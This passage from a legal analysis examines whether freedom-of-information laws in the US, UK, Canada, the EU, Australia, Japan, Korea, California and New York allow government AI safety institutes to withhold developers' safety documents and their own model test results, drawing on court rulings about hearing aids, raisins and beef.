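These limits could matter for documents about how a developer manages risk. In February 2021 a federal judge in New York refused to treat details of Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that they were closely tied to things like sales figures. A few weeks earlier, a judge in Washington had ruled that a report on a bank's controls against financial crime, which described the bank's technology, was commercial. A description of an AI model's safeguards looks more like the bank's report, since a rival could copy the technology. CAISI would need to explain what is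 commercial about a memo on which executives approve a launch, because that looks more like Volkswagen's programme.

### What "confidential" means

For 45 years, the leading test of confidentiality came from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision. An agency had to show that disclosure would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

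In 1992 the court limited that test to information that companies have to provide. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* concerned safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given to the regulator. The court held that volunteered commercial information is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. This suits AI developers, who also volunteer safety information to the government and would keep much of it private.

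The Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Court found nothing in the US Act about "substantial competitive harm" and gave "confidential" its dictionary meaning of private or secret. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

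In every case, the owner must have kept the information private. The Court left open whether the government must also have given an assurance of privacy, because the Agriculture Department had long promised retailers that it would keep their data private. The Department of Justice notes that trial judges in Washington have since kept using *Critical Mass* and have treated a missing assurance as only one factor. Other judges have assumed, without deciding, that an assurance is necessary.

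An assurance of confidentiality can be implicit, but several courts have held that companies cannot expect confidentiality if the agency told them it would publish the information. In 2021 a federal judge in California went further, reading a loan application form's mention of the US Act as a warning that the agency might disclose the information, and finding that the agency had given no assurance. A court could read a testing agreement the same way if it mentions the US Act without promising confidentiality.

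CAISI would also need evidence from the developer. Judges look at whether a company restricts access to the information, marks it confidential, makes people sign confidentiality agreements and keeps it out of public documents. They generally want sworn statements with specific facts. In 2022 a judge in Washington rejected the Agriculture Department's claim because it relied on officials' impressions of how an industry viewed the information. Courts have rejected unsworn letters from companies as hearsay. British tribunals also want evidence from the company, but AISI can usually rely on less formal evidence.

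### Foreseeable harm

Agencies must still show harm in some cases after *Argus Leader*. The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. This requirement didn't apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper made its request in 2011.

Courts disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. In 2019 a trial judge in Washington required the government to explain how disclosure would cause "genuine harm" to the company's economic interests and so discourage others from submitting similar information. The judge acknowledged that this partly replaced the test the Supreme Court had just rejected. A California judge made withholding much easier the same year, ruling that the exemption protects privacy itself, so any disclosure of private information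 causes the relevant harm.

The most authoritative decision so far is *Seife v. FDA* (2022), from the federal appeals court in New York. Charles Seife, a science journalist, wanted records about the FDA's approval of a drug for muscular dystrophy. The court held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial and financial interests, so the agency must show foreseeable harm to those interests. It found that the FDA had shown such harm and ruled against Seife.

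Later trial court decisions in Washington show how much detail an agency must give to justify withholding information. In September 2022 a judge ruled that the Federal Communications Commission reasonably feared companies would become less candid, but that its evidence of competitive harm was too vague. That December another judge accepted the Federal Reserve's argument that release would cause economic harm and might make a company less willing to volunteer information.

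CAISI could make the Federal Reserve's argument convincingly, because CAISI depends on developers choosing to cooperate. It would still have to connect the harm to the specific information it wanted to withhold. For example, the risk that developers would stop talking to CAISI is a weak reason to withhold a paragraph that repeats a company's press release.

A requester can sue where it lives or has its main place of business, where the records are, or in Washington, D.C. A rival with offices in San Francisco could therefore avoid the lenient California approach by suing in Washington, D.C.

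### Results that CAISI produces itself

Exemption 4 covers commercial information only if the government obtained it from a "person". Companies, state governments and foreign government agencies count as persons, but US federal agencies do not. Information that the US government generates is therefore outside the exemption, even if releasing it might hurt a company.

The rule is simple for a company's report and for an agency's independent analysis, but much of CAISI's work will combine the two. Courts have applied Exemption 4 to government documents that summarise or rework a company's information. In one case, the exemption covered a ratio that an agency had calculated from figures supplied by employers. In another, it covered a company's name even in emails between officials, because the company had provided its name to join a security programme. But in 1999 a court refused to protect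 a health department audit, because it was the government's own analysis and not simply a summary of what others had said.

Two decisions are more favourable to developers. In *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004), the federal appeals court for California and other western states found that the government had obtained inspectors' notes on the weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture of raisins from a person, even though the inspectors had made the observations themselves during plant visits. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA*, which concerned a request for records about the Boeing 737 MAX, a judge in 2021 allowed the aviation regulator to withhold some of its own comments because they contained Boeing's information and could let others work out more of it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2023.

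CAISI might argue that its test scores are like the raisin inspectors' notes, because both record the qualities of a private company's product. But a score also depends on CAISI's questions and marking, and in 1969 a New York court refused to protect the government's own test data on hearing aids, even though the devices came from outside the government. The *Flyers Rights* reasoning would protect fewer results. It would cover a test log that quotes a model's hidden instructions, because releasing the log would reveal the developer's information, but it normally wouldn't cover a statement that the model solved 62% of hacking problems.

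Under the same rule, Exemption 4 could cover a confidential commercial finding that AISI sends to CAISI, but might not cover an identical finding that CAISI makes itself. A 1977 appeals court decision treated a foreign government agency as a "person", and the information the agency supplies need not concern its own business.

### Laws that require or allow secrecy

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal law protects. That law must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information. A law passed since late 2009 must also mention Exemption 3 specifically.

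The most useful law for CAISI is 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, which governs cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and outside partners. Subsection (c)(7) forbids disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information, a protection that mostly repeats Exemption 4. It also lets a laboratory protect information that the joint research produces, for up to five years after its development, if the information would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the partner supplied it.

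That second protection treats the government's results as if they had come from the company, so it fills the gap in Exemption 4. Five years of protection should be enough for most test scores because developers replace their models quickly. But the laboratory may choose whether to use the protection, which applies only if CAISI's deal with the developer is a cooperative research agreement. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists court decisions from 1996 and 2002 that accepted subsection (c) as a withholding statute.

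The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about digital threats. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists exemption from disclosure under the US Freedom of Information Act among the law's protections. The exemption covers "defensive measures" and "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them.

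A developer's report that attackers can use its model to steal users' files would probably qualify for the disclosure protection. A trick for making a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is a less clear case, because it need not threaten any computer system or the data on it. The protection applies to what companies share with the government, so it would not normally cover a weakness that CAISI found without the developer's help.

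The law's future is uncertain. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when a government shutdown began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). The President signed an extension in February 2026, after what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes as a string of short renewals and occasional lapses. Another extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that this stopgap measure became law in early September.

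The law is therefore in force in early December 2026, but only just. Industry groups want Congress to renew it until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the law lapses again, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not what they share afterwards.

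The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industry and national defence, matters less at present. It lets the President demand information from companies, and section 705 keeps that information confidential if the company asks, unless the President decides that secrecy would be contrary to national defence. President Biden used the Act in an October 2023 order to require reports from developers of the largest AI models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Section 705 would not normally cover documents that developers volunteer to CAISI, because it protects information that the government collects under the Act.

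Section 705 is also due to expire on 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include it among the four sections of the Act that never expire. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the expiring sections to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

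When NIST investigates building failures, a law lets its director withhold information the investigators received if disclosure might endanger public safety. The Department of Justice lists a 2011 ruling that accepted this law under Exemption 3. The law would not cover AI testing, but Congress could give CAISI a similar power.

### Classified information and internal advice

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. Under President Obama's 2009 classification order, the information must fall into a listed category, and an official must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include weapons of mass destruction, scientific matters related to national security, and information foreign governments provide in confidence.

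NIST describes CAISI's evaluations as unclassified, so Exemption 1 will not cover most of its files automatically. The 2009 order lets officials classify a document even after someone has requested it, but they must review each document individually and involve a senior official. They could possibly classify a record that explains how to get a model to write dangerous malware, but an ordinary comparison of two chatbots would be much harder to classify.

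Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep secret in a lawsuit. One of its main purposes is to let officials discuss decisions frankly. A draft report or a memo recommending further tests could qualify, but facts generally don't. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit rejected vague claims of harm under this exemption and required the government to explain concretely how disclosure would damage its discussions.

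Correspondence with a developer probably falls outside Exemption 5. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal government documents, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. An AI company discussing its own model with CAISI is also pursuing its own interests.

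Exemption 5 also protects some of the government's own commercial information, but the leading case, *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), dealt with information that the government generates while awarding a contract. CAISI's scores don't help the government get a better price for anything, so this protection is unlikely to cover them.

The US Act has no equivalent of section 22A, the UK exemption for unfinished research. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the government tried to use Exemption 5 to withhold data and questionnaires from a smoking study, but the D.C. Circuit refused to recognise a general privilege for confidential research. CAISI could not withhold a set of scores simply because it had not finished its report, although it might withhold the draft report.

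### How a developer can oppose release

Executive Order 12600 (1987) gives companies a chance to object before an agency releases their confidential commercial information. The agency must notify a company that designated the material as confidential, or whenever it has reason to believe that disclosure could cause substantial competitive harm. It must then give the company a reasonable time to object. If the agency decides to release the material anyway, it must explain why in writing and tell the company the planned release date.

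But the order covers records that the company provided. It does not require CAISI to warn a developer before releasing CAISI's own report on the developer's model, unless the report contains the developer's confidential information. A developer that wants a warning in every case should ask for one in its testing agreement.

The developer can also sue to stop a release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to block disclosure of workforce information it had filed as a government contractor. The Supreme Court held that the US Act's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so a company cannot sue under the US Act to enforce an exemption. A company can, however, use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to overturn the agency's decision on the ground that release would break another law.

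That other law is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Offenders face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their jobs. The law also covers information about a company's processes, operations and finances that isn't a trade secret. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that it covers at least everything Exemption 4 does. So when Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold confidential commercial information, the Trade Secrets Act normally requires it to.

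The Supreme Court broadened the meaning of "confidential" in *Argus Leader*. The Department of Justice points out that this may have extended Exemption 4 to information that the Trade Secrets Act does not cover. If so, CAISI could lawfully choose to release some information that Exemption 4 covers. The federal appeals court for the western states left this question open in 2022.

The Trade Secrets Act does not let an agency withhold information that falls outside Exemption 4. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Trade Secrets Act is not a withholding law under Exemption 3, and when no exemption applies, the US Act itself authorizes officials to disclose the information. A developer could not use the Trade Secrets Act to block the release of CAISI's test scores unless it showed that an exemption covered them.

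In these suits, judges normally review the evidence the agency had when it decided. A developer should therefore put its best arguments in a detailed, sworn objection to CAISI at the notice stage. The UK Act gives developers no comparable right to sue.

### The example file under the US Act

Suppose the rival sends its request to CAISI a month before the developer launches the model. The rival already knows about the model, so CAISI has to decide what it can withhold from the five documents. If the developer had not announced the model, CAISI might refuse to say whether it had any records, on the ground that the model's existence was confidential commercial information.

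CAISI could withhold most of the safeguards description under Exemption 4. Parts that explain how the developer built the safeguards might be trade secrets. The rest would probably count as confidential commercial information if the developer had kept it private and could show that a rival would benefit from it. The Trade Secrets Act would then probably forbid CAISI from releasing it. If the description contradicted the developer's advertising, a British requester could argue that the public interest justified disclosure, but that argument would not work against Exemption 4.

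The table of test scores is the hardest record for CAISI to withhold. CAISI wrote the questions, ran the test and calculated the results, so a court could well find that it had not obtained them from a "person". If the testing took place under a cooperative research agreement, CAISI's best argument would be the five-year protection for joint results. Otherwise it would have to persuade a judge to follow *Lion Raisins*, or show that particular entries revealed the developer's secrets. Exemption 1 might cover results with serious security implications. Exemption 5 could protect a draft discussion of what the scores mean, but probably not the scores themselves.

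Without a cooperative research agreement, the rival would have a better chance of getting the scores from CAISI than from AISI. CAISI has no equivalent of section 43(2), which covers commercial harm no matter who produced the scores.

The planned release date is easier to protect, because it came from the developer and would help a competitor. Exemption 4 could therefore cover it even if one CAISI official sent the email to another. After the launch, the date would no longer be private. CAISI could also remove personal details under Exemption 6, which protects privacy, but it would have to release any harmless information that remained.

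The access agreement contains negotiated terms, and American courts have differed on whether such terms count as information obtained from the company. In 2016 a New York judge ordered disclosure of terms in immigration detention contracts because the government had negotiated and agreed to them, not simply obtained them from the contractors. But in 2002 a judge in Washington treated a negotiated royalty rate as information from the company, which had originally supplied the figure. A court would probably protect a technical annex that the developer wrote and release standard clauses. It could rule either way on a price or usage limit that the developer proposed.

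The private test questions may be the hardest records for CAISI to withhold. If a contractor wrote them and sells similar tests, Exemption 4 could apply. If CAISI wrote them, it could try to classify those about weapons or hacking. It could also use the five-year protection for questions it developed with a company under a cooperative research agreement, if they would qualify as confidential commercial information. Neither option is likely to cover an ordinary set of reasoning questions.

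Some courts used to let agencies withhold internal material under Exemption 2 if its release would help people get around the rules. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on explosives at a naval base, by limiting Exemption 2 to records about personnel matters, such as hiring and discipline. The US Act therefore has no exemption that covers information simply because its release would spoil a test.

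## Disclosure laws in the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan, Korea and US states

British and American officials can find it harder to withhold their own test results than a developer's documents. Canada is stricter, and its officials usually can't cite a company's commercial interests to withhold the results of government product tests. The European Union applies the same commercial exception to test results and developers' documents. California and New York, by contrast, have exempted certain AI safety reports in advance.

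### Canada's rule on government product tests

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has the same initials as the American CAISI. Canada's federal industry department leads it, with research support from the National Research Council. The Access to Information Act applies to both the department and the council. Canadian citizens, permanent residents, and any person or corporation present in Canada can make requests. A foreign developer with a Toronto office could therefore request records about a competitor.

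Section 20(1) of the Government of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) gives companies strong protection. Officials must refuse to release:

- a company's trade secrets;
- confidential commercial, scientific or technical information that a company supplied and has consistently kept confidential;
- information whose release could reasonably be expected to cause a company material financial loss or harm its competitive position;
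- information whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with a company's negotiations.

A description of a model's safeguards would normally fit the second category, which doesn't require proof of harm. For the third category, which does, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2012 that the risk of harm must be "considerably above a mere possibility", according to the Government of Canada's *Access to Information Manual*.

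Under section 20(2), however, officials can't use any of these section 20(1) grounds to withhold the results of product or environmental tests that a government body ran itself or had someone else run for it, even if the results reveal a trade secret. When they release the results, they must also explain in writing how the tests were done.

If Canada's section 20(2) covers AI testing, the table of scores in the example file loses its commercial protection there. AISI could withhold the table before the launch if it had evidence that release would hurt the developer, but that evidence would make no difference in Canada.

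The rule could also expose some of what the developer told the testers. *Section 20(2),(5)(6)* (2008), an archived checklist for investigators from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, counts explanations that make results understandable as part of the results. Suppose a report explains that a model failed because its filter checks only English text. The developer might consider that detail secret, but a requester could argue that the score makes no sense without it.

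### Does testing an AI model count as product testing?

The Act doesn't define "product testing". Under the manual, the words have their ordinary meaning and are broad enough to cover any kind of product testing. Its examples of a product are "any good, animal or vegetable", which leaves some doubt about software that customers use over the internet. The Commissioner's checklist is more helpful to requesters because it includes questions about what a tested service does and who receives it. However, in 2021 the Commissioner withdrew the guide that contained the checklist.

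The courts have also read the rule broadly. In *Dekalb Canada Inc. v. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada* (2001), a seed company tried to stop the agriculture department from releasing the results of checks on its seeds. The Federal Court of Appeal held that checking the seeds' quality was product testing and dismissed the company's appeal.

A chatbot that a company already sells would probably count as a product under section 20(2). An AI developer could point out that the court relied on the Seeds Act, which authorises regulations on how seeds may be "tested", and that the Canadian institute has no similar law behind it. But section 20(2) doesn't require one, and the institute describes some of its work as "joint testing".

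An unreleased model is a harder case, because the developer might say that it is still doing research and could change the model or never sell it. A requester could reply that section 20(2) doesn't require a product to be on sale, and that pre-release testing is useful because it examines something close to what customers will get. The requester seems to have the better argument if the developer has already set a launch date, as in the example file. The requester's argument would be weaker for an early experimental model.

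Under section 20(4), the rule also excludes preliminary tests whose purpose is to develop methods of testing. If the institute tried a new hacking test on three models to find out whether the test worked, it could treat those scores as preliminary. The exclusion could cover a lot of AI testing, because the methods are still changing quickly. Calling the scores preliminary would be less convincing if the institute then used them to warn ministers about one of the models.

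### What paying for a test would change

Section 20(2) doesn't apply if the government did the testing for a fee, as a service to someone outside government. The manual's example is product testing that the National Research Council does commercially. The rule also doesn't cover tests that a company runs itself and sends to the government, so the developer's own scores would keep their protection.

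A developer might therefore want to pay the institute to test its model. Payment alone wouldn't be enough, because the testing must also be a service to the developer. If the institute tests a model to help the government understand its risks, the testing looks like the government's own work, whoever pays. Giving the institute free access to the model or free computing power would be even less likely to count as a fee.

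Even a real commercial contract wouldn't guarantee secrecy. It would only let officials consider section 20(1) again. Because the government produced the scores, officials would probably have to rely on the risk of financial or competitive harm, and the developer would need evidence of that risk. If developers could get more secrecy by paying for tests, the tests would also look less independent.

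A confidentiality clause can't prevent disclosure, because it doesn't override the Act. Officials must notify the developer before releasing results under section 20(2), but the developer can argue only that the rule doesn't apply, not that the scores would embarrass it or help a competitor. If it loses, it can ask the Federal Court to review the decision.

### What Canada could still withhold

The product-testing rule removes only the protections in section 20(1). The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Section 20(2), (5) and (6)* (2008) explains that officials must release the test results unless another exemption applies. Several other exemptions could apply to AI tests.

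Section 16 lets officials withhold information that could help someone commit an offence, including technical information about weapons or about weaknesses in computer systems. That could cover instructions for getting a model to write malware. Section 22, which Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) lists under "Testing procedures, tests and audits", lets officials withhold details of tests if release would spoil the tests or their results. It fits the private test questions in the example file much better than anything in the US Act. The Canadian institute would still have to explain its methods when it released scores, but it could probably do that without revealing every question.

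Officials can also delay release. Section 18 protects a government researcher's chance to publish first, and section 26 lets officials withhold material that the government expects to publish within 90 days. A request made a month before a launch might fail if the institute planned to publish its scores soon afterwards.

Canada treats test results from foreign governments differently from its own. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two countries would share information about advanced AI and explore coordinated evaluations. If AISI sent its scores to Canada in confidence, section 13 would require Canadian officials to withhold them unless Britain consented to their release or published them itself. If the Canadian institute tested the same model, its own scores could fall under section 20(2). It could then withhold them to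 protect relations with Britain only if it reasonably expected release to damage those relations. A developer that lets both governments test a model should therefore consider which one runs each test.

Canada also has a public interest override for company information, in section 20(6). Officials may release the information if doing so serves public health, public safety or environmental protection and that interest clearly outweighs the harm to the company. The override doesn't cover trade secrets, so a trade secret is safer in the developer's own description of its safeguards than in the government's test results.

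### Safety reports held by the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) applies to its files. Under the regulation, EU citizens and residents, and companies with a registered office in a member state, have a right to access documents that the Commission has received as well as those it has written.

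The EU's AI Office receives documents much like the safeguards description in the example file. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Providers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also give the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards.

Under Article 4(2) of the access regulation, the Commission must refuse a request if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". The exception applies no matter who wrote the document, so it can also cover the AI Office's own test results. The same paragraph protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, which could help the Commission withhold results while it is examining a model. Article 4(1) protects public security and has no public interest override. It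 could cover a report that explains how a model helped testers design a weapon.

Requesters rarely benefit from the public-interest override. The EU courts expect them to give specific reasons why the public needs a particular document, and general arguments about transparency usually fail. Wyatt (2019) examines the courts' approach critically in *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*. Someone requesting an AI safety report would do better to argue that a model on sale poses a particular danger than that the public deserves to know about AI risk. A rival that only wants to compare products would have very little public interest to cite.

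The AI Act adds its own duty of secrecy. Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains while applying the Act, including trade secrets and source code.

A separate secrecy law can be enough to justify withholding information under section 44 of the UK Act or Exemption 3 of the US Act, but the EU regulation has no equivalent exception. Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the access regulation. Article 78 is therefore better read as supporting a claim of commercial harm, not as replacing the test in Article 4. The Commission would still need to consider whether it could release part of a report, such as passages the developer had already published.

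### The EU's rules for formal investigations

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out rules for evaluating models, and more detailed rules that apply once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. It allows the Commission to require access to a model's weights and source code, and to have the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Outside experts who carry out evaluations must keep what they learn confidential.

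Article 9 of these rules forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets in documents it obtained for the proceedings, with some exceptions. The Commission can require a company to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim or find an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission must give a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before releasing anything.

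Margoni and King (2026) argued in April that trade secrecy under the AI Act should depend on independent review by an authority, and that such a system might already exist in some form. Article 9, adopted three months later, seems close to what they proposed, because a company can claim that information is secret but the Commission decides whether the claim is justified.

A developer under investigation can also see parts of the Commission's file, including documents from other companies. The developer itself gets redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, which may include competitors' secrets, but they can't pass the contents on to their client.

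These rules don't mention requests from the general public, but they could still affect them. In merger, cartel and state aid cases, the EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing documents from the file would cause harm, partly because each system has its own limits on who can see the file. The Commission could make the same argument about AI proceedings, though it would be less persuasive for a routine safety report unconnected to an investigation. The courts have refused to presume that all the data in drug approval files are confidential.

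The Commission also has less reason than AISI or CAISI to argue that disclosure would scare developers away, because it can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. Developers could still send shorter reports or leave out anything the law doesn't require. But the Commission would need to explain why it couldn't use its legal powers to get the missing information.

### Australia, Japan and Korea

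Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so the Freedom of Information Act 1982 applies to it. Section 47 exempts trade secrets and other information that would lose some or all of its commercial value if released, and it has no public interest test. Section 47G covers other information whose release would unreasonably harm a business, but the department must release it unless doing so would be contrary to the public interest. Both sections can apply to the government's own test results. Section 47E protects test methods and the purpose of particular tests, subject to the same public interest condition.

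Japan set up its institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body separate from the ministries. A 2001 law on information held by such bodies therefore applies, and anyone can make a request. The law protects information whose release would probably harm a company's competitive position. It also protects information that a company volunteered at the agency's request on condition of secrecy, if companies normally keep such information private or the condition was otherwise reasonable. This makes a promise of confidentiality matter more in Japan than in Canada. But the agency must release either kind of information when this is necessary to protect someone's life, health, livelihood or property.

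South Korea also launched its institute in 2024, inside the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The Official Information Disclosure Act covers public research bodies of this kind. It exempts business secrets if release would seriously harm a company's legitimate interests, except when people need the information to protect their lives or health from the company's activities. A similar exception applies to illegal or unfair business activities. A separate exemption covers information about tests and technology development if release would seriously interfere with that work. The institute could use this exemption to withhold unfinished results or private test questions.

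### Secrecy written into state AI laws

The California and New York legislatures have exempted whole categories of AI safety reports from public records requests, so officials don't have to decide whether each report contains a trade secret.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Subdivision (f) of the reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts these reports and summaries from the California Public Records Act, along with reports from employees who use the law's whistleblower procedure.

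The exemption has no harm test, public interest test or expiry date, so even the harmless parts of an old incident report stay exempt. The public will instead get a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summaries might show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer had the most.

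New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, much as California does. The act also exempts reports on risks from internal use, but it lacks California's exemption for employees' reports.

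New York's wording may have left a gap. The Act exempts assessments of internal-use risks made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them to the state is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court might well reject this, because the Act elsewhere requires the office to let developers submit them confidentially. New York's ordinary exemption for trade secrets and competitive harm would also remain available.

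Both states balance this secrecy by requiring developers to publish some safety information. In New York, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They can black out trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, so readers can see that something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years.

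A state exemption doesn't bind the federal government. California can forward incident reports to federal agencies, and if one reached CAISI, federal officials would apply the US Act. Exemption 4 could protect the developer's secrets, but officials would have to consider the report's contents and might have to release parts that California could have withheld automatically.

Neither state's exemption covers results that a government tester produces itself. Congress or the UK Parliament could copy these exemptions to protect company documents, but would need different wording to protect test scores.

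| Law | Company documents | Government test results | Public interest override |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Exempt if release would undermine commercial interests | Same exception, plus investigations and public security | Yes, except for public security |
| Canada's Access to Information Act | Trade secrets and confidential information exempt | No commercial exemption for product tests, unless done as a paid service | Health, safety and environment only, and not for trade secrets |
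| Australia's Freedom of Information Act | Trade secrets and commercially valuable information exempt | Same rules, plus protection for test methods | Yes for other business information, no for trade secrets |
| Japan's 2001 law | Exempt if release would harm the company, or if volunteered on reasonable terms of secrecy | Exempt if release would harm the company or the agency's work | Yes, including to protect life, health, livelihood or property |
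| Korea's Official Information Disclosure Act | Business secrets exempt if release would cause serious harm | Same rule, plus protection for testing work | To protect people from harmful, illegal or unfair business activities |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and internal-use risk assessments exempt | No special rule | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California, from January 2027 | No special rule | None |

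## Court rulings on test data and company secrets held by other regulators

California and New York decided in advance whether some AI safety reports can be kept secret. Elsewhere, judges often have to decide. The rulings most relevant to a request for an AI test file concern hearing aids, beef, medicines, pesticides and a waste contract. Judges have often protected what a company writes about how it makes its product, but a government laboratory's own findings about the product are harder to withhold.

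### Hearing-aid scores

In 1955 the US Veterans Administration (VA) began testing hearing aids to decide which models to buy for veterans. Manufacturers that wanted a contract had to supply samples for testing. The National Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, ran the tests in this dispute.

In September 1967, Consumers Union, the non-profit group that publishes *Consumer Reports*, asked for the raw scores, the overall score for each model, and the formulas used to calculate the overall scores from the raw ones. It later limited the request to the 1968 contract year. The VA refused because it had told manufacturers that the results were mainly for its own use.

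In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, Judge Croake (1969) found that no exemption in the US Act covered any of these records. Exemption 4 did not apply because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. Government staff had produced the data at public expense, and it made no difference that the samples were free. Croake also found that the data contained no trade secrets, because anyone with the right equipment could reproduce it. The VA had not promised secrecy either, since its 1968 invitation to bid warned manufacturers that the agency might lose control of the data.

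Even so, he ordered the VA to release only the raw scores. He believed that a judge could refuse to order disclosure of records that no exemption covered if the agency proved that releasing them would do significantly more harm than good.

| 1968 record | Did the judge order release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, such as measurements of distortion | Yes | The VA could add notes to prevent misunderstanding |
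| Overall quality score for each model | No | Buyers might choose the top-rated model even if it did not suit their hearing loss |
| Formulas for calculating the overall score | No | Manufacturers might design hearing aids to do well in the test |

Both sides appealed. The VA then changed its policy, gave Consumers Union everything it had asked for and dropped its own appeal. At the hearing, the government conceded that no exemption covered the results and that no public interest justified withholding them. In *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Veterans Administration* (1971), Judge Anderson therefore dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether Croake had the power he claimed. Later that year, the D.C. Circuit held in *Soucie v. David* that judges have no such general power.

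The surviving part of the 1969 decision helps requesters. CAISI's private test questions resemble the VA's formulas, since developers who saw the questions could train their models to do well on them. But CAISI would need an exemption to withhold the questions, so it could not rely on Croake's reason for keeping the formulas secret.

The VA had also predicted that manufacturers would submit fewer models if it released the overall scores. Croake found no concrete evidence for this, because no manufacturer had said it would submit fewer. In 1974 the National Bureau of Standards reported that 123 models were in that year's programme, so testing continued after the VA opened its files. The figure does not show whether some manufacturers had dropped out.

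### How Tyson kept its beef documents secret

In March 2023 Tyson Foods launched Brazen Beef, which it said produced at least 10% less greenhouse gas than ordinary beef. The Agriculture Department's food safety service approved a "climate friendly" label. In July the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, asked for the service's communications with Tyson about it.

The Food Safety and Inspection Service released 106 pages with parts blacked out, and it found more records after the Environmental Working Group sued. By the end, the two sides were arguing about whether the service could withhold Tyson's method of accounting for emissions and a table of emission sources from the company's production plan. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2026 that it could withhold both, in the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).

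The group argued that the documents only assessed the beef's effect on the climate. Mehta disagreed because the table showed where suppliers could change their farming to cut emissions, and Tyson could not sell the beef under that label without the process. He therefore considered the documents trade secrets about production. He contrasted them with data about a finished product's safety or performance, such as the airbag features that the D.C. Circuit had refused to treat as trade secrets.

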